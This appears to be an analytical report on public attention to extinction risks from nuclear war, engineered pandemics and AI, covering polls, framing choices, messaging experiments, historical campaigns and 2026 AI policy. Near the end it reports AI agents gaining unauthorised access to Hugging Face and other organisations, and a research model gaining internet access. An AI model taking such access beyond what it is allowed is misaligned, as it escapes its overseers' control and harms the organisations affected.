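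A study of 268 scholarly accounts of American policy since 1945, described by the political-science website Good Authority, found that the government was no more likely to make a significant change when the public considered an issue the country's most important problem. If officials often act without public pressure, public attention is a poor guide to how much they are doing. Peters and Hogwood, however, found a link between public concern and changes to government agencies. Perhaps creating an office in response to public concern is easier than assembling a coalition for a major law.

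Delegating to specialists makes sense only if people could find out that the specialists were failing. A government could have poor safeguards against accidental nuclear war for decades without a visible failure, and secrecy would hide many of the warning signs. People also seem misinformed about what they have delegated. In one of Coleman and colleagues' studies, the median American thought the world spent 2% of its income on reducing the risk of extinction. The world's military budgets alone exceed that, but much of the money pays for weapons and forces whose effect on the risk is disputed.

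Delegation therefore plausibly explains much of the lack of public discussion about nuclear war and engineered pandemics, but the people responsible may not be doing the work well. It is a weaker explanation for AI, because governments have left most of the safety work to the companies.

### Why AI rose in 2026

By autumn 2026, AI had probably overtaken nuclear war and engineered pandemics as a subject of public argument about extinction, though the autumn polls didn't include a comparison of the three. The public-good problem, voters' indifference to prevention and the lack of past catastrophes don't explain this, because they apply to AI at least as strongly as to the other threats and on their own would have kept it obscure. They may still explain why governments do little in response to public concern.

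The media's need for events to report fits the growth in public discussion of AI much better. AI companies release new systems every few months, and in 2026 reporters had real break-ins by AI agents to describe. Secrecy also helps explain the difference between the threats, because anyone can try a chatbot but hardly anyone can inspect a warhead or a modified virus. But secrecy doesn't explain the timing, since chatbots had been open to the public since 2022 and American concern about AI ending humanity still fell between 2023 and late 2024.

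Industry warnings alone can't explain the timing either, since concern also fell after the technologists' open letter of 2023. In 2026 the warnings came alongside incidents, and companies were calling for a slowdown, which seemed to go against their interests. That may have made the warnings more believable, although a slowdown that applied to everyone would hurt a leading company less than stopping alone. Lack of trust probably mattered too. In September's Reuters/Ipsos poll, three in four Americans said AI companies weren't doing enough, so most people were not content to leave the problem to them.

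It is easy to fit several causes to a single rise after the fact. Downs's cycle at least gives pollsters a prediction they can check. If it applies to AI, public concern will fall once people learn what they would have to give up for a slowdown, but it will stay higher than it was before 2026.

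## Choosing how to present a threat to the public

People who learn about nuclear weapons from a defence minister may want the opposite policies from people who learn about them from a Hiroshima survivor. Anyone who wants the public to take a threat seriously has to decide what kind of problem to call it, how frightening to make it sound and what to ask of the audience. Researchers have tested some of these choices, though seldom with messages about extinction.

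### Nuclear weapons as protection, disaster or countdown

Governments with nuclear weapons usually present them as protection. NATO's leaders wrote in 2022 that the purpose of the alliance's nuclear forces is to "preserve peace, prevent coercion and deter aggression". This framing draws attention to wars the weapons may have prevented, and away from what would happen if deterrence failed.

Disarmament campaigners, doctors and survivors describe nuclear war as a humanitarian disaster. They won a treaty banning nuclear weapons, which came into force in 2021, though no nuclear-armed state has joined it. *The Doomsday Clock and Nuclear Reality* (2026), a campaigner's article in Common Dreams, calls deterrence a "gross fallacy" that is certain to fail while the weapons exist. At a constant risk of 0.1% a year, though, it would take almost 700 years for a war to become more likely than not. Campaigners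 also tend to say less about what a rival would do if only one side disarmed.

Scientists often use the Doomsday Clock to present threats to the public. On 27 January 2026, its Science and Security Board moved it to 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, *It is now 85 seconds to midnight*, 2026). It was at 89 seconds in 2025. The board's reasons included nuclear weapons, AI, biological threats and climate change, according to ZNetwork's *It Is 85 Seconds To Midnight* (2026).

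The Clock has no scale, so nobody can convert its time into a probability. In 1991 it stood at 17 minutes to midnight, according to Nation Thailand's *Doomsday Clock* (2026). That is 12 times as far from midnight as in 2026, but the board does not claim that the danger is now 12 times as great. A reader also can't tell how much of the latest four-second move was due to warheads and how much to AI.

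Sources differ on what midnight on the Doomsday Clock means. *Doomsday Clock 2026* (Rogers, 2026) describes it as the moment when people will have made the Earth uninhabitable, while Nation Thailand describes it as a catastrophe that threatens civilisation. Some readers may therefore think of extinction and others of a disaster with survivors.

### Engineered pandemics as disease, weapon or accident

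Health officials treat an engineered pandemic as one more outbreak to prepare for. The pandemic agreement World Health Organization members adopted in May 2025 covers detecting outbreaks, sharing samples and distributing vaccines, whatever the source of the disease. Most of this would also help against an engineered organism, but the approach can obscure the possibility that an attacker designs a pathogen to evade existing vaccines or releases it in many places at once.

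Ministers and intelligence agencies are more likely to talk about weapons and terrorism. In February 2003 the US secretary of state, Colin Powell, held up a small vial at the United Nations Security Council to show how little anthrax could do great harm. He was arguing that Iraq had biological weapons, but inspectors later found no stockpiles. Security warnings often rely on secret evidence that the public can't check, and a false warning makes the next one harder to believe. Such warnings also direct attention to foreign enemies, when an outbreak might come from an accident at a respected laboratory.

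Some biologists, and critics of their work, prefer to talk about laboratory safety. They worry especially about "gain-of-function" research, which can make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. The Lowy Institute's *Existential risk is a whole-of-society challenge* cites this research and biological weapons as particular reasons to fear that a future pandemic could threaten humanity's existence. Governments can change laboratory rules, but the subject has become tied to the argument over whether COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan, so people may judge a proposed safety rule by which side it seems to support.

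### AI as extinction risk, present harm, hype or race

Safety researchers and some company leaders present AI as a possible cause of extinction. Scholars of discrimination, privacy and work more often present it as already causing harm, such as biased decisions, faked sexual images and lost jobs. Other critics treat talk of extinction as company hype, though a company can profit from a warning even if it is true.

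Politicians often describe AI as a race. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a ban on developing superintelligence, and President Trump rejected the idea because he wanted America to lead the AI race, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). The same metaphor can also support stopping. *AI for peace* (Diaz-Maurin, 2026) reports that Nobel laureates and religious leaders who met at the Vatican in July urged governments to halt the arms races in both AI and nuclear weapons.

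Many people accept more than one of these descriptions. In its September poll, CBS News found that most Americans thought the United States must develop AI faster than China, but they also generally wanted development to slow down. Both could happen only if China slowed down more. Listeners who hear only about a race find a negotiated slowdown hard to imagine, while those who hear only about extinction risk may wonder what China will do.

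### Setting AI beside pandemics and nuclear war

The best-known comparison of the three threats is a one-sentence statement that the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation, published in May 2023. It said that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and named pandemics and nuclear war as other risks to whole societies. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

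The comparison is reasonable as a claim about priority. Any of the three could kill enormous numbers of people across many countries, and no government can deal with any of them alone. The signatories did not claim that the threats are equally likely or that the same policies would work against all of them.

Comparing AI to nuclear war and pandemics may make the evidence that AI could cause extinction seem stronger than it is. Pandemics have killed millions of people and atomic bombs have destroyed two cities, while the case for extinction from AI is still mostly argument. The comparison may also make AI's worst case seem milder than it is, because nuclear war and most pandemics would probably leave survivors, and an AI that people could not stop might leave none.

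The means of control also differ. Nine governments have nuclear weapons, and inspectors can look for the uranium and plutonium needed to make them. Thousands of companies use AI, and a finished system is a file that somebody could copy. Training the most powerful systems takes huge data centres, which are easier to find than a copied file, so nuclear controls are a better model for regulating training than for controlling finished systems. Nobody wants a nuclear war or a pandemic, but hundreds of millions of people want what AI can do. In that respect AI is more like research on pathogens, which can produce both vaccines and dangerous organisms.

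The statement was short enough that people who disagreed about policy could all sign it, including those who wanted to stop building advanced AI and the heads of companies that were building it. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) collects results from polls that used the statement's exact words. In July 2023, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, but in 2024 only about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. The statement is also easy to agree with because it doesn't mention anything that people would have to give up.

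### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

A month after the statement, the journal *Nature* published an editorial calling for an end to talk of a future AI doomsday when AI was already posing risks. *Big bang, low bar* disputes this, arguing that the bigger a possible disaster is, the less likely it has to be to deserve serious attention. According to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*, a House of Lords committee considered apocalyptic fears exaggerated and a possible distraction for policymakers, but would not rule out a catastrophe.

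According to one version of the distraction argument, talk of extinction makes AI seem powerful and so attracts investment, and the resulting excitement draws attention away from people AI is already harming. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions both steps. ChatGPT's success could have caused the investment and the fear of extinction separately, and more investment need not mean less interest in present harms. The paper does accept that executives can distract from those harms when they resist regulation and offer to regulate themselves.

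In experiments by Hoes and Gilardi, reading headlines about AI catastrophe did not consistently make people less concerned about immediate harms. The headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe by only about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, and people still thought immediate harms were more likely.

In one of the experiments, participants rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a weak sign of distraction. The drop narrowly missed the usual standard for statistical significance after a correction for the number of tests (p = 0.051), and the larger experiment did not replicate it.

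We can learn more about readers than about governments from the experiments. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that they leave open how existential risk affects institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. A person can worry about two dangers at once, but a regulator with ten inspectors who assigns six to extinction risks has only four left to work on discrimination. To test whether one risk draws resources from another in this way, researchers would have to track budgets and staff time.

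### Telling people about nuclear winter

In January 2023, Ingram tested whether information about nuclear winter would change what people wanted their government to do (*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control*, 2023). He recruited 1,500 people each in Britain and the United States. Half of each group looked for one minute at two graphics about the famine that could follow a nuclear war, with estimates from the study by Xia and colleagues. Ingram told them that scientists disagreed about its scale.

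Everyone then read invented news reports in which Ukraine fired missiles deep into Russia, and Russia responded by detonating three nuclear weapons over Ukraine, killing at least 15,000 people. They rated several possible responses, including a nuclear strike on Russia.

| | Supported a nuclear strike without the graphics | With the graphics | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **United States** | 158 of 750 (21.1%) | 131 of 750 (17.5%) | 3.6 points |
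| **Britain** | 157 of 750 (20.9%) | 135 of 750 (18.0%) | 2.9 points |

Ingram reports these differences as falls of 16% and 13%, which sound much larger because they compare the number of supporters in one group with the number in the other. By the usual test, the difference is statistically significant when the two countries are combined (p = 0.02) but not in either country alone, although Ingram describes all his main findings as significant. The graphics probably reduced support for a nuclear strike, but only by about three people in every hundred.

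Ingram emphasises the larger effects among supporters of the parties then in government. Support fell from 24.6% to 15.8% among Democrats and from 33.3% to 22.3% among British Conservatives, though the British figure comes from only about 235 people, too few to be sure of the effect. In the American sample, the number of Democrats who supported a strike fell by 30 but the total number of supporters fell by only 27, so the graphics did not reduce support among everyone else. The graphics may have persuaded mainly people who trusted the president who would have to make the decision, or the pattern may be a coincidence, as often happens when researchers divide a sample into smaller groups.

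The experiment also can't show that nuclear winter was the persuasive part. The graphics covered immediate deaths as well as famine, so they may simply have reminded people that nuclear war is terrible. Ingram asked participants how much the wish to avoid killing foreign civilians or causing a global famine influenced them, but did not report their answers. A better test would show one group the immediate deaths and another the famine.

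Other research makes Ingram's general result more believable, though this account of it comes from World BEYOND War, a group that campaigns against war. *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans’ Support* describes survey experiments from 2018 in which vivid information about what nuclear weapons do to a city made Americans less willing to support using them, as did information about possible retaliation.

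### Messages about AI

Researchers have run few tests of messages about extinction from AI. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 publications on public attitudes to AI and found that artificial general intelligence, the kind of broadly capable system that most extinction scenarios involve, was almost absent from the empirical work.

Greg Kestin and Nate Soares surveyed the audience before and after an event at Harvard University in March 2026. Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for about 13 minutes. Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised some counterarguments. The audience also asked questions.

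The median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or a similarly severe loss of human power rose from the 40–60% range before the event to the 60–80% range afterwards. The change looks large because people chose from a few wide ranges. The average rose by only about six percentage points. Of the 89 people whose answers the researchers could match, 29 raised their estimates, six lowered them and 54 did not change them. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject before, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. None of the ten self-described experts raised their estimates, and two lowered them.

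This is weak evidence about how the general public would respond:

- People chose to attend an event about a book whose title predicts everyone's death, and their estimates beforehand were already far above the 5% median in the 2023 survey of AI researchers.
- Only about half of the roughly 180 people present completed both surveys in a way that allowed matching.
- There was no comparison group that heard a different talk or no talk.
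- The second survey came immediately after the event, when people may have felt some pressure to agree, and nobody checked whether their new opinions lasted.
- The question asked people to assume that AI companies would continue largely without outside interference, which probably raised the estimates.
- Soares was both the speaker and one of the researchers.

Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these limits. Their result suggests that an hour of argument can shift the views of some interested newcomers, but not that similar events would persuade people who would never have attended.

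In one part of *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026), 97 Americans read extracts from articles about severe dangers from AI, including a comparison with the power of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they had a worse opinion of AI's effect on society and less confidence in safety testing. The results on loss of control were inconclusive.

The change in opinion about society is the more reliable finding, because people answered the same question before and after reading. Hou and colleagues asked different questions about safety testing before and after, which may explain part of that change. They also gave 718 other people neutral articles that described AI either in human terms, such as "think", or in more mechanical ones. The choice of words made little difference, so campaigners and critics who argue about such vocabulary may overestimate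 its importance, at least for a single reading.

Personal stories may work better than articles at making a danger feel real. In *The As-If Machine*, Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) had people write, with an AI system's help, about how a policy problem would disrupt their own lives. This made the problem feel closer than an expert's story did, by 0.36 standard deviations in an experiment on science funding and 0.38 in one on cyberattacks on satellites. Compared with the expert's story, it also increased support for action, but less consistently, by 0.54 standard deviations for protecting satellites and only 0.16 for science funding.

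A personal story also suits near-extinction better than extinction. A person can imagine coping without satellite navigation for a week, but extinction leaves no one whose life a story could describe afterwards. Writers can describe the days before the end, or a smaller disaster with survivors, but readers may then respond to the smaller disaster instead of to extinction.

### Fear, and something to do about it

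In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that whether frightening messages make audiences give up, as people often object, depends on two judgements. People first ask whether the danger is serious and could affect them. If they think so, they consider whether anything they could do would work. If they see something that would, they try to control the danger. Otherwise they try to control their fear, for example by denying the danger or avoiding the subject.

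In a 1965 experiment, Howard Leventhal and colleagues gave Yale students a booklet urging them to get a tetanus vaccination. Some versions were much more frightening than others, but this made little difference to how many students got vaccinated. Some students also got a campus map showing the health centre and a suggestion to plan a time to go. About 28% of them got vaccinated, compared with 3% of those who had only the general advice. The students already knew roughly where the health centre was, so making a plan seems to have mattered, though the numbers were small.

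In 2015, Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues combined the results of many experiments on frightening messages, with more than 27,000 participants in total. The messages had a modest positive effect on attitudes, intentions and behaviour. They worked better when they told people that effective action was possible, and the researchers found no circumstances in which they reliably backfired. This is fairly good evidence that fear doesn't usually paralyse people, and it supports telling the public what they can do about a threat where effective action exists.

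Most of this research is about health, where people can protect themselves by getting vaccinated or giving up smoking. The nearest equivalent for nuclear war is advice about sheltering. *Nuclear weapons risk communication* (2020) describes an experiment on preparedness messages, prompted by concern that much of the American public is ill-prepared to take life-saving action. Going indoors could protect someone from fallout if they were far enough from the explosion, but it would not prevent a war or the famine afterwards. New York's video gave this kind of advice and attracted ridicule, so a feasible action isn't enough if it seems absurdly small compared with the danger.

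Preventing extinction takes collective action, and one person has little influence on it. In its 2026 Clock announcement, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists called for limits on nuclear arsenals, international guidelines on AI and agreements on biological threats. These are all jobs for governments, so ordinary people could only demand that their leaders act. Naming a particular bill and the politician who will vote on it would give people a more specific action to take, much as a map of the health centre does, but researchers have not yet tested whether this works for extinction risks.

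A warning can also weaken confidence in the remedy it is meant to promote. Hou and colleagues found that people who read about AI's dangers became less confident that safety testing would help. Their doubts may have been justified, but if the effect was real, campaigners for mandatory testing would have to explain what better tests could achieve, as well as why AI is dangerous.

### How a threat becomes partisan

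In 2023 American conservatives were slightly more worried than liberals about AI ending humanity. By September 2026, according to YouGov, liberals' concern had risen so much that they were much more worried than conservatives.

Other September polls give different impressions of the divide. CBS News found that people's views of AI did not closely follow their party. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a large gap between Democrats and Republicans over whether the risks were "very serious". The Blaze divided the answers to the Politico poll by how people voted in 2024 and emphasised how similar the two sides were. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* describes an Associated Press poll on AI and the environment. The table puts liberals, Democrats and voters on the left in one column and their opponents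 in the other, although these groups are not identical.

| Question | Left | Right | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, 2023 | 42% | 45% | −3 points |
| Concerned that AI will end humanity, September 2026 | 61% | 44% | 17 |
| AI will almost certainly destroy humanity | 17% | 17% | 0 |
| At least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 72% | 61% | 11 |
| Favour a pause in AI development | 58% | 44% | 14 |
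| Risks of AI are "very serious" | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Highly concerned about AI's effect on the environment | About 67% | About 40% | About 27 |

Supporters of both parties share the most extreme fear equally, and they differ most over the environment, which already divided the parties. How people present AI may therefore affect how partisan the issue becomes. A campaigner who links AI risk to climate change could gain support on the left and lose it on the right. By contrast, about 60% of people in the Associated Press poll supported limits on new data centres, whatever their party.

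People also judge a problem partly by the solution proposed for it. In a 2014 experiment, Troy Campbell and Aaron Kay found that Republicans were much more likely to accept a scientific statement about global warming after reading about a free-market solution than after reading about government regulation. If the proposed answer to the danger from AI is a ban, people who dislike regulation may doubt the danger, and people who distrust technology companies may be too quick to believe in it.

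Party leaders can speed up the division by taking opposite sides, because many voters with no firm opinion follow politicians they trust. Trump and Sanders had begun to do this by September 2026, but the division was not complete. Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former Trump adviser, headlined the same Washington event that month, and both wanted a stronger response to AI. Concern among conservatives had also held steady since 2023, so they had not reacted to liberal alarm by dismissing the danger.

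A threat may get more attention if one political party adopts it as its issue, since parties are good at campaigning. But policies to address it may then last only until the next election, which is a serious problem for dangers that will continue for decades. Partisanship is also a serious problem for treaties, which need a two-thirds vote in the US Senate.

### One estimate written in three ways

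The AI experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament gave a median 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100. That is about 0.04% a year, roughly twice the average person's yearly chance of dying on the road. A journalist could turn the estimate into any of these invented headlines:

| Headline | What it conveys | What it hides | What it risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "AI could wipe out humanity, experts warn" | The harm would be total, and informed people take it seriously | The probability, the date and the disagreement among forecasters | Some readers will think extinction is likely, and others will dismiss the story as scaremongering |
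| "Experts see 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100" | The size of the risk and the period it covers | The estimate is a median from about 30 people, and superforecasters gave 0.38% | Readers may treat a judgement as a measurement, or think 3% is too small to matter |
| "AI extinction twice as likely to kill you as a road accident" | A small yearly probability can exceed a familiar danger | One figure comes from counting deaths and the other from opinion, and road risk varies greatly between people | Readers who discover the difference may stop trusting the writer |

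The percentage is the best of the three, because readers can compare it with other estimates and decide how much it matters. But the form of a number can also affect people's reactions. In a study that Paul Slovic and colleagues published in 2000, 21% of clinicians refused to discharge a psychiatric patient when told that similar patients had a 20% chance of committing violence. When the wording was "20 out of every 100" similar patients, 41% refused, perhaps because it made them picture the violent ones. "Three chances in a hundred" might likewise alarm more people than "3%", though the effect may be weaker because a hundred Earths are harder to picture than a hundred patients.

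A fuller version could read: "In 2022, about 30 AI specialists gave a median 3% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. Skilled general forecasters put it at 0.38%. Nobody can yet test either figure." This would make a poor headline, but it would fit in the article's first paragraph. An editor who wanted readers to act could add what a particular government was considering and when it would decide.

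## Checking whether past waves of attention reduced the danger

A threat can get a lot of attention and remain just as dangerous, so the complaint that people discuss these threats too little matters only if more discussion would lead someone to reduce the danger. Past waves of attention are the best evidence of whether it would, but they are easy to misread. A crisis can frighten voters and leaders at the same time, so a treaty that follows a wave of protest might have come without the protest.

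The results also differ in legal force. Laws, treaties in force and conditions on government grants are binding. Speeches, declarations and voluntary pledges can change what people do, but whoever made them can drop them without penalty.

### Fallout and the test ban

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll that exploded with about two and a half times the expected force. Fallout sickened Marshall Islanders and the crew of a Japanese fishing boat, the *Lucky Dragon*. One crew member died that September. Millions of people in Japan signed petitions against the bomb. In 1958 scientists and volunteers in St Louis began collecting baby teeth, and showed that the teeth contained rising amounts of strontium-90, a radioactive product of nuclear tests that the body absorbs like calcium.

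The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in August 1963 that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. There is good evidence that public concern contributed to the treaty. When President Kennedy presented it on television, he spoke of children with cancer in their bones. Norman Cousins, a founder of the main American campaign against testing, had carried messages between Kennedy and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, and then helped organise support for the treaty before the Senate voted.

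But Americans had worried about fallout for years without getting a treaty. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 gave both leaders a new reason to reduce tension, and they also hoped to make it harder for other countries to develop a bomb. They gave up little by signing the treaty, because they could still test underground, and the United States carried out more nuclear tests after signing it than before.

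Public pressure probably affected what the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty covered more than whether it was signed. The treaty banned the tests that put strontium-90 in children's teeth but still allowed tests underground. It has lasted more than 60 years and was a success for public health, but it did little to slow the arms race. It also deprived campaigners of their most persuasive evidence, which may be one reason American concern about nuclear war had fallen so far by 1964. A treaty banning all nuclear tests was not adopted until 1996 and has never entered into force.

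### The freeze movement and *The Day After*

In 1980 Randall Forsberg, an American arms researcher, proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. President Reagan's military build-up and his officials' talk of fighting a limited nuclear war helped turn this "freeze" into a mass movement. About a million people demonstrated in New York in June 1982, and that autumn voters supported a freeze in nine of the ten states that held referendums on it.

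The nuclear freeze movement did not achieve a freeze. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding resolution supporting one in 1983, but the Senate rejected a similar resolution, and in 1984 Reagan won 49 states against an opponent who supported the idea. The movement had more success on narrower issues. In 1985 Congress limited deployment of the new MX missile to 50, half the number Reagan wanted, although doubts about the missile's cost and vulnerability also contributed to the limit.

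On 20 November 1983 about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. William Adams and colleagues at George Washington University surveyed people just before and just after the broadcast, and found almost no change in their opinions about defence and arms control. Stanley Feldman and Lee Sigelman, who interviewed the same people before and after, found modest effects, more on how much people thought about nuclear war than on the policies they wanted. The film had been controversial for weeks beforehand, so some of its influence may have come before the first interviews. Still, these studies are evidence against the idea that one powerful broadcast can turn the public against a policy.

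The film may have mattered more to Reagan, who saw it in October 1983 and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". In the same entry he concluded that the country had to do everything it could to have a deterrent and to prevent nuclear war, a conclusion that supporters of the build-up and of the freeze could each cite in part.

### What moved Reagan and Gorbachev

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty that eliminated all their ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. The two countries destroyed 2,692 missiles and let inspectors watch. The New York Review of Books says in passing that the alarming forecasts of nuclear winter "helped move" the two men to negotiate reductions. Gorbachev gave this some support in a 2000 interview, when he called the scientists' models a great stimulus to act. But his recollection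 may be unreliable, because he was explaining a popular decision many years later and the explanation flatters him.

Other explanations fit the timing better. Reagan had disliked nuclear weapons long before the protests. In November 1983 the NATO exercise Able Archer alarmed some Soviet officials, and when Reagan learned how frightened they had been, he began to speak in more conciliatory terms. Gorbachev came to power in 1985 with a weak economy and good reason to cut military spending. After the Chernobyl accident of 1986, he saw what radiation could do even without a war. Some of Reagan's supporters credit the arms build-up, including the missiles that NATO deployed in Europe from late 1983 despite huge demonstrations.

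The strongest evidence that the protests influenced policy is that Reagan first proposed eliminating medium-range missiles in November 1981, weeks after hundreds of thousands of people had marched in European cities. Some of his advisers liked the offer because they expected the Soviet Union to refuse it, which it did. Six years later, Gorbachev accepted a very similar proposal. The protests had helped prompt the original offer, but it took a new Soviet leader to turn it into a treaty. Warnings about nuclear winter may have strengthened Gorbachev's resolve, but there is little reason to think he would have acted differently without them.

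The American freeze movement had lost most of its strength by 1987, when the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. The treaty lasted another three decades without a strong movement behind it, until the United States withdrew in 2019 after accusing Russia of cheating. The withdrawal did not lead to protests like those of 1982. By then, world stockpiles had fallen by more than 80% from their peak, but much of that reduction came after the Soviet Union collapsed.

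### Biologists who regulated themselves

In July 1974 the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues publicly asked other scientists to postpone certain experiments that joined DNA from different organisms, because they feared that someone might create a dangerous microbe by accident. The following February about 150 people, nearly all scientists, met at Asilomar in California and agreed that most of this research could resume with precautions that matched the estimated risk. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) turned these ideas into rules in 1976, and scientists who broke them could lose their grants.

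Wider public attention came mostly after the meeting. The city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, stopped some experiments at Harvard and MIT for several months, and Congress considered several bills but passed none. Scientists had an interest in writing their own rules before politicians did. That doesn't make the rules bad, and revised versions still apply about 50 years later.

It is unclear how much danger they removed, because the experiments turned out to be safer than many people had feared. The organisers also deliberately left biological weapons off the agenda. At about the same time, the Soviet Union was building a huge secret programme that would use genetic engineering to make such weapons. The Asilomar meeting could do nothing about that programme, because the meeting relied on scientists who wanted to be careful and on funders who could check their work.

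The dispute over altered bird flu in 2011 and 2012 led to only weak rules. Leading flu researchers agreed in January 2012 to suspend the experiments for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. The US government began reviewing some of the dangerous research it funded. In October 2014 it stopped funding certain experiments on influenza and two coronaviruses, but the immediate cause was a series of accidents at federal laboratories, including one that exposed staff to anthrax. It lifted that pause in 2017 and set up a review panel, which considered only a handful of projects over the next several years. In May 2025, after the argument about the origin of COVID-19 made the subject partisan, President Trump ordered a new halt to funding for dangerous gain-of-function research.

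Accidents and changes of government have repeatedly altered these rules. Like the NIH rules, they have depended mainly on federal money, so they restrain privately funded laboratories much less.

### What governments kept after COVID-19

COVID-19 is the strongest evidence that public attention is not enough. It gave almost everyone on Earth a reason to care about pandemics, yet the long-term response was small. In 2022 the White House asked Congress for $88 billion over five years to prepare for future outbreaks, about 0.5% of COVID-19's estimated cost to the country. Congress did not fund the plan. It created a permanent White House office for pandemic preparedness, but the office had almost no staff by mid-2025. In August 2025 the health department cancelled about $500 million of work on mRNA vaccines, the kind that reached the public first in 2020.

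Some measures lasted longer. The national system for finding viruses in wastewater, which began in 2020, was still running five years later. Most governments accepted binding amendments to the International Health Regulations, which came into force in September 2025, though the United States rejected them. The new pandemic agreement left the hardest question, how countries would share virus samples and the vaccines made from them, to a later annex.

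Attention to Covid-19 also produced a backlash. In 2021 *Kaiser Health News* counted at least 26 American states that had passed laws limiting the powers of public health officials. Many voters saw the closure of schools and businesses as the main harm, and politicians responded. Some pandemic restrictions had been excessive, but states that limited these powers may now respond more slowly to a deadlier virus.

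### The first wave of alarm about AI

After the release of ChatGPT and the open letters of 2023, President Biden ordered companies that trained the most powerful AI models to report their safety tests to the government. The order was binding, but Congress had not put it into law, and Trump revoked it in January 2025, less than 15 months after Biden issued it.

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed meetings on AI. Hickok and Rotenberg (2026), in *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, say the meetings led to a report that emphasised funding for AI, while bills on deceptive election material, high-risk systems and privacy failed despite support from both parties. They argue that secrecy contributed by keeping the proposals from reporters and the public. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations. Hickok and Rotenberg had opposed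 the closed meetings from the start, and public hearings might not have changed the result. But their explanation would account for how AI could be widely discussed while the bills about it remained little known.

Binding rules came from the European Union and California. The EU had proposed its AI Act in 2021, before the wave of attention began, and its lawmakers added duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared. Since August 2025, developers of the most powerful of these models have had to assess and reduce severe risks. The attention helped in Europe because a suitable law was already halfway through the legislature. California passed a law in 2025 that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests new models, is also still operating after the attention of 2023 faded.

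### Incidents and appeals in 2026

In July 2026 many of OpenAI's AI agents gained unauthorised access to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the company has since told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. In September, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. It strengthened its security and resumed training on 1 October, less than two weeks after the incident. Later that month, two outside groups, METR and Redwood Research, said they had found several other weaknesses in OpenAI's internal system and had not verified the company's repairs.

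On 12 September Dario Amodei of Anthropic published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He called for independent evaluators inside AI companies, coordination among companies on the pace of progress, and cooperation among governments. Anthropic committed to having independent evaluators, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, promised to do the same.

At the United Nations Security Council on 23 September, Altman warned that "we could lose control of the future to AI", and Amodei asked governments to agree on common standards for testing, according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). The British foreign secretary said they were right. The American representative opposed any new system of global governance, and the Council could not have imposed one over a United States veto. The Council had also met about AI in 2023 and 2024, according to Arab News' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks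 as systems grow more powerful*.

Amodei also promised that Anthropic would slow down as much as necessary to make each new system safe. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who spoke at the same meeting, thought governments should not rely on companies for this. In Yeni Şafak's *OpenAI, Anthropic chiefs warn UN against unilateral AI control*, he says the race is "the product of choices" made by the companies and calls for binding international rules. Such rules would also address the companies' worry that they would fall behind if they slowed down alone.

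### From the White House accord to December

On 29 September six companies signed a one-page accord with Trump. They agreed to monitor their models for dangerous behaviour, set up internal teams to check the monitoring, hire outside auditors, and have independent board members review the results. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a law firm's summary, adds that a new federal "Super Intelligence Force" must report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days, by about the start of February 2027.

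Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it has no formal means of enforcement, as Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) points out. On 3 December the companies and the White House agreed on some deadlines, which makes it easier to check whether the promises are kept. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) reports that the companies are to hire their auditors by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027.

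Congress had been considering something stronger. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a September draft that would have given AI companies a legal duty of care, let the government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws. The talks had stalled by the day of the accord, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026).

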